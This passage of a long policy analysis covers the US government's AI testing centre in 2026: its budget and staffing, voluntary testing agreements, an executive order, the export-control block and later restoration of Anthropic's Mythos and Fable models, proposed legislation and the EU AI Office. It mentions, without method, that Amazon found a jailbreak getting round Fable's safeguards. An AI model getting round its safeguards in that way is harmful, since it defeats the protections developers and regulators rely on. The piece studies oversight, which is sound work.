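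A group this small is easily weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes departures and the lack of a permanent leader. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If the staff estimate is right, those three are at least a tenth of its staff.

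### The British institute's larger budget

Published comparisons of CAISI's and UK AISI's budgets differ mostly because they use different figures for CAISI. Transformer wrote that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, based on a CAISI figure of $15 million that includes the loan. That implies a UK AISI budget of just under $90 million. ABC News used only the $10 million appropriation and put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI.

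The Federation of American Scientists gave a third ratio, putting CAISI's budget at roughly one-tenth of the British institute's, which would make the British budget about $100 million. That figure may reflect the British institute's initial funding of £100 million (about $125 million), which was not necessarily an annual amount. Mahmood, citing the UK science department, gives a total commitment of over $330 million, which would last about four years at $80–90 million a year.

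Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. That would be more than 60 people if CAISI has 20, or more than 90 if it has 30, though Transformer may have used a different figure for CAISI.

Britain's $80–90 million is a better benchmark for what CAISI needs than a figure scaled to the size of each government, because it pays for an institute that already tests many of the same models. IFP uses a scaled figure, which makes the gap look much larger. If the United States spent the same share of its national budget on testing as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year, but testing a model costs about the same in both countries.

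### Comparisons with industry

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, or about $5.4 million an hour. At that rate, the company took in an amount equal to CAISI's $10 million appropriation in under two hours.

This comparison helps explain why the government struggles to compete for staff. It also suggests that the industry could afford to pay for testing, since the $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI is less than 0.2% of one company's annual revenue. But it does not show that $10 million is too little. A company's revenue has to cover the costs of serving millions of customers, while CAISI only has to examine the product. A tester might do excellent work on a budget that is a tiny fraction of a developer's revenue, as food inspectors do in their industry.

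The cost of running a test is better evidence. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran models on a single set of open mathematics problems, and the computing cost over $220,000. Under IFP's formula, a team of ten would get about $310,000 a year for computing, so one such test would use roughly 70% of it. CAISI's entire appropriation would pay for about 45 such tests, with no money left for staff.

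CAISI does not mainly test mathematics, and a quiz on laboratory methods would cost much less than days of work on unsolved problems. A developer might also let the testers use its model for free. But tests of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack resemble the expensive kind, because the model works for a long time and the testers have to repeat the attempt with different tools. IFP's 8% for computing therefore looks low for a centre that runs many of these tests.

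### Why experts turn the jobs down

Pay is the most obvious problem. Mahmood puts the 2025 limit on ordinary federal salaries at $195,200, and the limit for the most senior executives at $250,600. The median software engineer in the AI industry earned over $500,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs often earn twice the limit for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times or more. With a limit of $195,200, that is about $390,000 and at least $976,000.

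Some people would accept lower pay. The Federation notes that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs, at drastically lower salaries, for more freedom in their research. A government centre that let them publish could appeal to the same people. CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026, so for now it has lost much of that appeal.

Slow hiring is also a problem, though a smaller one than it used to be. Under the usual federal process, managers have to rank candidates by rigid rules. Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip most of this process for technical AI jobs until 2028. Mahmood concedes that finding suitable candidates is now harder than choosing among them. The Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce in 2025 probably made this worse, since government jobs no longer look as secure as they did.

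Conflicts of interest are harder to solve, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have usually worked for the companies that make them. Federal rules may require them to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost them far more than the cut in salary. The rules have good reason to require this, since a tester who owned Anthropic shares could profit from a favourable report on Anthropic or a damaging one on OpenAI.

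Selling the shares does not end every conflict of interest. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, CAISI kept his general advice but lost his help with evaluating models, which is CAISI's main task. Having worked at an AI company can also be a political liability. Transformer reported that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

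### Ways to recruit them

Paying a few specialists more would add little to a government budget. Agencies can already offer bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring. But total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600, so a tester at the top of the ordinary scale can gain at most $55,400. Raising 25 such testers to that ceiling would cost about $1.4 million a year before overheads, and they would still earn about half the industry median.

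Paying the same 25 people $500,000 each would add about $7.6 million a year, three-quarters of CAISI's appropriation. The government would also need to exempt them from the pay ceiling. The Office of Personnel Management can already allow higher pay for critical positions, and Mahmood proposes that Congress let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules, as the Pentagon can in other fields. CAISI is small enough that 20 hires could make up most of its staff.

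Recruits would give up less if appointments were short. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". The US Tech Force, an existing government scheme of this kind, places groups of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Plenty of people will therefore consider a technical job in government, but the figure doesn't show how many of them could test a frontier model.

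Agencies pay fellows from their own budgets. Mahmood suggests that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' salaries. That is $50,000 per fellow, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. CAISI could get useful engineers at that price, but many would leave soon after learning the work.

Mahmood also proposes a reserve of experts who would keep their company jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon. This could work well for building government software, but it is a bad way to staff a testing centre, because someone on loan from one AI company would see a competitor's unreleased models. Borrowing staff from universities and non-profit groups is safer, and an existing programme allows it and lets the lending institution share the cost.

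The most ambitious idea is a federally funded research centre, which a university or other outside organisation runs for a government sponsor, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such a centre does not have to follow civil service hiring rules. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a small one for AI, with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation's example of a large centre is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

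That comparison probably understates the cost of the large version. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 per employee on everything from salaries to buildings, which is less than the top ordinary federal salary. A laboratory that paid enough to compete with AI companies could hire far fewer than 700 people for the same money. Recent centres have also taken about 18 months to open after they were first announced. The Federation itself mentions complaints that some sponsors have micromanaged their centres and that some centres have drifted from their original purpose.

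### How much to spend

IFP worked out two budgets for CAISI. A "limited" version at $26 million a year could run basic tests of new models for the most serious risks, but would have little capacity to work with companies or foreign governments. An "equipped" version at $84 million could carry out everything in the AI Action Plan. IFP assigns $24.6 million of that to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field. The rest covers work such as bringing in experts and coordinating with industry, and pays for support staff, contracts and computing.

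Mahmood recommends $50–100 million a year. The Federation's enlarged centre, with 80 to 150 technical staff, would cost $67–155 million a year to run. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has written a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million.

| Budget | Amount a year | Technical staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10 million | About 22 |
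| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | About 44 |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | About 57 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | About 59 |
| Mahmood's proposal | $50–100 million | About 110–220 |
| IFP's equipped version | $84 million | About 185 |
| Obernolte's own estimate | About $100 million | About 220 |
| Federation's enlarged centre | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150, by its own plan |

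Except for the Federation's, each staff number is the whole budget divided by IFP's cost per employee. These numbers are probably too high for the larger budgets, which would also pay for support staff and more computing.

Several of these proposals cluster around $80–100 million, but their estimates are not independent. IFP consulted testing organisations and compared its staffing with UK AISI's, so its estimate is unsurprisingly close to the British budget. All of these writers also want a larger centre, though they do not all share the same politics. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, agrees that CAISI needs more capacity.

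### Obernolte's bill and the 2027 budget

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, which would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Authorising the money does not provide it, so CAISI would still depend on a separate spending bill each year.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

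Transformer attributed the lower figure to House rules, under which a bill like this could not give the centre more than the appropriations committee's ceiling of $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this sum CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The bill's figure is lower than the $27 million that President Trump requested for 2027. The White House prepared that request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials in spring 2026. IFP thinks the request no longer matches the urgency of the problem.

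Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), which would fund NIST, had been ready for debate since May. The committee's Democrats objected that it would cut NIST and other science agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* accompanies a competing bill worth $81 billion across all the departments and agencies it covers. The government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws normally keep agencies at the previous year's level, which for CAISI means about $10 million a year with no new loan.

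The administration could give the centre more money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move about 70% of it. Giving the centre the full $84 million would use about 11% of that and leave less for NIST's other laboratories. IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept money from industry and charities for fellowships and partnerships. If AI companies became major donors, they would be helping pay for their own examiners, so the foundation would need to refuse their money for anything connected with testing.

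### Money without authority

Transformer argues that even with as much money as UK AISI has, CAISI might still lack the authority to do its job. With ten times the budget, the centre could have produced a far better report on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but the same officials could still have ignored it.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, because a company benefits when skilled outsiders find flaws in its models. But a well-funded tester with no power over releases is also convenient for the companies it tests.

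The British experience suggests that money can achieve something even without legal authority. UK AISI cannot order a company to do anything either, yet Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Once someone has shown a company how to reproduce a flaw, the company has good reason to fix it, whether or not the law requires it.

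The comparison is imperfect because CAISI may have reported flaws privately, and UK AISI has closer ties to the rest of its government as well as more money. Still, a larger CAISI would probably find more flaws that companies are willing to fix. Extra staff would help much less when a company disputes a finding, or when fixing the flaw would delay a valuable product.

### The case against a larger agency

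One objection is that other parts of the government may be better suited to some of the work. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA already has the secure computers and cyber specialists that CAISI would have to pay for. In a letter, Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's open research helps companies and outside researchers, who would get much less from classified results.

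Kratsios has a narrower idea of the centre's purpose. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he told Congress CAISI should concentrate on technical standards, which he said NIST is "really good at". A centre that mainly wrote standards would need fewer testers and no vault for model weights. But Kratsios later agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and specifically mentioned model testing. Standards for testing would also be hard to write well without people who regularly test models.

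Governments also risk paying for tests that companies run themselves. IFP says industry already excels at measuring models' general abilities, so it budgets few staff for this even in the larger version of its proposal. The case for leaving tests to industry is weaker for dangerous abilities, because a company has an interest in a reassuring result and the government has classified knowledge that the company lacks.

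The centre would find it hard to grow fast enough to use the money. Going from about 25 people to 185 would mean hiring about 160 specialists whom AI companies also want. If the centre doubled in size every year, this would take almost three years, and experienced testers would spend many of their hours interviewing and training recruits. Even the Federation planned for its enlarged centre to take more than 18 months to reach full capacity. A budget that started near the President's $27 million and rose as the centre filled its posts would avoid leaving tens of millions of dollars unspent in the first year. Congress would need to commit to the later increases in advance, because few people will leave an AI company for a job whose funding may disappear after a year.

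## Giving government testers access, authority and independence

Even a well-funded tester can examine only the models that developers hand over, and its findings protect people only if someone acts on them. In 2026 the US centre kept its access to models, but it lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments. Higher-ranking officials decided what happened to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

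### The voluntary testing agreements

The centre made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

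Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before its public release, assess it again afterwards and do research with the developer. Experts from other agencies may take part. Some testing can happen on classified systems, which is useful when the test questions are themselves secret, as questions about weapon design might be.

All of this depends on the developer's consent. A company can decline to submit a model, or submit it too late for thorough testing. CAISI mentioned no minimum testing period or penalty for refusing in its May announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that some frontier developers had no agreement at all.

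CAISI can report a bad result to the company and other agencies. The company may then fix the problem, dispute the finding or release the model anyway. To block the release, the government needs another legal power, such as the export control law that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used in June 2026.

Companies still have reasons to cooperate. The testers may find flaws that a company's own staff missed, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that developers who go ahead without the government's approval could face legal and financial retaliation. This threat probably makes refusals rare, but it is a poor substitute for a rule because a company cannot tell in advance which test result would lead to retaliation.

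### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June assigned the classified tests of hacking ability to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and set a deadline of 60 days. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

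CAISI does not appear in the order. The commerce secretary has a right to be consulted, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute. That right was a late addition, since a draft from May left the secretary out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

The definition of a covered model depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process. The Brennan Center added that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and that the order did not explain how the agency would find people for the new work.

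The Brennan Center also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers had finished, or if they and the developer disagreed about a fix. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model.

### Burns, the missing web page and the end of public reports

CAISI's own troubles had started in April, when Collin Burns spent four days as director. According to the Commerce Department, Burns was still completing his entry formalities when it chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, for the job (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had Burns removed once it realised he came from Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

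Both accounts can be true, because the department could have replaced Burns at the White House's request without mentioning it. If the Post was right, the next director had reason to worry about how the White House would react to a report favourable to Anthropic.

Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information that CNA summarised. The White House was therefore involved in running CAISI about six months before the public heard of any plan to move its staff.

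On 11 May, Rozen, a Reuters journalist, reported that the Commerce Department had taken down its web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The department gave no explanation. The removal probably mattered little, since NIST's own announcement of the agreements has stayed online and there is no sign that the testing stopped.

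The loss of public reports was more serious. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause them while the government carried out the executive order. CAISI would still evaluate models and share the results inside government. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the article, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

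There is a good case for keeping some findings secret, because a detailed description of how a model's safeguards fail would help an attacker. But the pause went much further. CAISI had also been publishing evaluations of Chinese models, including one that found significant security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. Businesses could use that information when choosing a model. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

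The pause also outlasted its stated purpose. The order's testing process was due by 1 August, but CAISSI had not resumed publishing by early November.

### The decision to block Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards. In June, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its business partner, found a "jailbreak", or a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

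On 12 June, Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction and said the company had to solve the problem quickly and would receive a letter imposing export controls. Amodei then realised that the ban on foreign users would force Anthropic to take the models offline altogether, and when he called back that night, Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

The officials had Amazon's warning, and an unnamed US official told Axios that the government had also run its own tests. CAISI may have run them, and Transformer reported that someone had briefed Fall on what the model could do. None of these results is public. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the government had grounds to restrict either several companies or none, and it needs to explain why it restricted only Anthropic.

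Fall apparently did not help make the decision. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions, including Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and the head of the export control bureau, but none were from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the order had gone out.

### The decision to restore them

CAISI had more influence over when the models came back. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. The agency heads then gave their approval one by one, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after Lutnick's call.

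Transformer's description of CAISI as peripheral therefore fits the decision to block the models better than the decision to restore them. Anthropic had to satisfy the testers during those 19 days because the export order stayed in force until officials were content. CAISI still had no power of its own, but this time an official with legal power was waiting for its answer.

The evidence for this is thin, however, because it comes from one unnamed official, who may have wanted the process to look more technical than it was. Transformer reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were meanwhile pressing the Commerce Department to help reopen access, so the testers were not the only people pushing for a particular result.

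Mitchell reported in July that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tried both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first set of changes. The researchers might have thought the safeguards strong in general but inadequate against this jailbreak. CAISI could have settled the question with a short public summary of its results, but it was under instructions not to publish, so the public had to rely on an anonymous official and the company selling the models.

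### The decision on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was trying to get GPT-5.6 approved at the same time. On 3 July Axios reported that the model was on hold and that OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government but could not see what officials were discussing with Anthropic. The framework under the executive order was not due for another month, so officials had no published threshold to apply to GPT-5.6.

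It is unclear which test results led the Commerce Department to approve the release, or whether any of the changes OpenAI made during the talks addressed a flaw that CAISI had found.

Influence over such decisions also depended heavily on personal standing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Lutnick had been out of favour but regained it after the Anthropic order. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. In a dispute like that, officials may give less weight to a careful technical report than to the standing of the person who delivers it.

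### Fall's resignation and the questions from Congress

Fall resigned in July after about three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, so the resignation should not be treated as a protest. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while continuing to run the institute. His double role may have helped, because the executive order gives the director of NIST a place in the consultations, but it also left CAISI with a part-time leader while other officials were taking over parts of its work.

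That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of security flaws across government. NDTV also noted that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI.

Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Budd had already raised the matter in a letter in June. CAISI had still not resumed publishing the reports by November.

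### The Super Intelligence Force and the move to the White House

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". By the end of the month NIST's web page on the subject was titled *Super intelligence*, and that autumn CAISI was renamed CAISSI. There is no sign that the new name changed the center's powers.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the force would answer directly to Trump and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

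Eight days later The Information reported the plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two articles may describe the same arrangement, and it is unclear whether anyone has formally changed jobs.

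A White House official defended the plan to The Information, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department and saying that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The events of June support this argument. If CAISI's staff had been in the room on 12 June, they could have told Lutnick whether other companies' models had the same flaw. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press also thought a move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

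Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He said decisions with such consequences for the public "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

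The fear has some basis, because Cairncross, one of the two officials the three would report to, was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing. The promised benefits are less certain. Congress decides the centre's budget, so a new reporting line would bring no money by itself. A small group of testers would also have fewer senior people to supervise its daily work. The move would look better if CAISI's assessments became public again, or if officials were seen to delay a release because of one.

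The administration has also turned to the companies for some of the checking. On 3 December its AI task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, had asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge and are not paid by the companies they test.

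### How UK AISI gets results without legal powers

Publicity gives UK AISI some of its influence. When OpenAI or Anthropic describes the institute's findings in its safety report, customers and competitors can read them, and the company will find it awkward to leave a serious flaw unfixed.

Transformer also attributed the institute's influence to its connections within government. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute's findings can thus reach the prime minister or the intelligence services without passing through many officials.

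The British case weakens one objection to the White House move, since Leung works very close to the head of government and few people seem to think this has ruined the institute. But UK AISI still publishes findings, so outsiders can notice if its conclusions suddenly change, whereas CAISI would be moving closer to political leaders while it publishes nothing. The British arrangement also depends on goodwill, because a prime minister who lost interest in AI safety could ignore Leung's advice and a company could stop submitting its models.

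The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on research and model testing, so CAISI could in principle learn from British findings, though it is not clear how much they share in practice. An obvious drawback is that the United States would be relying on another country to find dangerous flaws in American products.

### Putting the centre in statute

Nearly everything that happened to CAISI in 2026 was possible because its duties are not written into law. Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would change that. Transformer expected it to protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it attract staff, who would have less reason to fear losing their jobs.

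The bill would mostly let the centre continue its present work, however. That would not by itself have kept Burns in his post, made the White House consult Fall about Mythos, or stopped Cairncross from ending the public reports. A law meant to prevent a repeat of 2026 would need more specific duties:

- The centre would have to publish a summary of each assessment within a set time after a model's release, and give any classified part to the relevant committees of Congress.
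- An official who wanted to block or approve a model would first have to obtain the centre's written findings, and explain any decision that departed from them. In an emergency the findings could follow within a few days.
- The administration would have to tell Congress why it had removed a director.

Under the second rule, Lutnick could still have acted against Anthropic on 12 June. But if CAISI had agreed with the outside experts that other models had the same flaw, he would soon have had to explain why he had not restricted those models.

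Two other proposals would change more. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act, which would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would also license private auditors and require frontier developers to use one. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make government review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

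| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Is it compulsory? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present agreements | CAISSI | No | The company decides, unless another agency uses its own powers |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISSI | No | Much as now |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors licensed by the centre | Yes, the developer must have an auditor | The company need not follow the auditor's advice |
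| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | The company must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release |

Only the American AI Security Act would give the testers' conclusions legal force, and it would assign that authority to the NSA. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

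That rule protects companies from endless delay, but models could go ahead without a full review if the agency has too few staff to finish in time. CAISI, the NSA and several other agencies took 19 days to resolve one flaw in Anthropic's models, even while treating it as a national emergency. Reviewing a new model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers is a much bigger job, and several developers might submit models in the same month. A safer rule would let models go ahead at the deadline only if they had already passed a short set of basic tests.

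### Moving the centre to another department

The AI Security and Innovation Act would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with a finding that a profitable product is unsafe.

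The Department of Energy seems the strongest candidate. It has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could help with the secure computers the centre lacks. The Pentagon knows more about military uses, but it is a large customer for AI. It declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give it unrestricted use of its models, and a federal judge found that decision unconstitutional. Anthropic would have little reason to trust a tester that answered to the Pentagon. The State Department's strength is diplomacy, which would help more with international testing agreements than with testing itself.

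Any move would disrupt a very small organisation. Staff might leave, and the companies might want to renegotiate their agreements. Moving to another department would also not have prevented the main problems of 2026, because the White House can overrule the secretary of energy as easily as the secretary of commerce. The Brennan Center instead proposes that Congress set up and fund an independent authority with the power to test models and perhaps license them. This would take longer but would deal more directly with political interference.

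Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, and Trahan may go ahead with another AI bill without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member is present, so a law giving the testers real independence from the White House would need either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

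## Writing and enforcing rules while models change

A law giving government testers more power would take time to pass and more time to become enforceable. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. In that time, AI models went from writing passable paragraphs to breaking into other companies' computers.

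### The pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma for governments that want to control a new technology. Early on, a government can change the technology cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

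Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote in 2011 about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. He argued that this happens because legislators tend to write statutes as if the technology will stay the same, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating old rules.

Passing laws faster would help with Marchant's problem, but it would not help legislators foresee harms. Expert staff help with both problems because they can notice a danger early and draft a rule for it quickly.

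The US Congress used to employ such experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its committees, and the office produced about 750 studies before a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995. Critics had complained that its reports often came too late to influence a vote. The office cost about $20 million a year, twice what Congress now gives CAISI, even before adjusting for inflation. Members can still ask the Congressional Research Service or the Government Accountability Office about AI, but they lost a staff whose only job was to study new technology. Nobody can know whether keeping the office would have led Congress to regulate AI sooner.

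### How far models advance during a two-year wait

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since been faster. In May 2026, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's figures for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and in June Anthropic estimated a doubling time of roughly four months.

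Suppose a government waits two years between passing a law and enforcing it, and AI models can complete one-hour tasks when the law passes. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every seven months, they could complete tasks of about 11 hours by the time enforcement begins. If it doubles every four months, they could complete tasks of 64 hours, or eight working days.

| Wait | Months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
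|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models, from law to enforcement | 24 | 64-fold | About 11-fold |
| Main EU high-risk duties, from law to their new date | 40 | About 1,000-fold | About 50-fold |
| The postponement of those high-risk duties alone | 16 | 16-fold | About 5-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from signature to effect | 12 | 8-fold | About 3-fold |

These figures assume 40 months of steady growth, which is not guaranteed. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it could not confirm that a model had reached 64 hours. A model that can work 64 times longer is also not necessarily 64 times more dangerous. But even the slowest growth in the table would be a problem for a law that names particular tests, because models may outgrow the tests before the law requires anyone to pass them.

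### The EU AI Act's long timetable

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. Systems for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, counted as "high-risk" and had to meet extra requirements. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and European legislators added such rules during the negotiations.

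The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Developers of new general-purpose models had to follow its rules from August 2025, but the EU AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models already on the market by August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

A package of amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

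The AI Office now has far more authority than CAISI or UK AISI. It can demand information, require access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model, withdraw or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. But the European Commission calls talks with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves these powers for cases where talking is not enough.

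### The AI Office's staff, vacancies and pay

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams just before its powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 34 of them worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She was probably counting only the regulation and compliance team.

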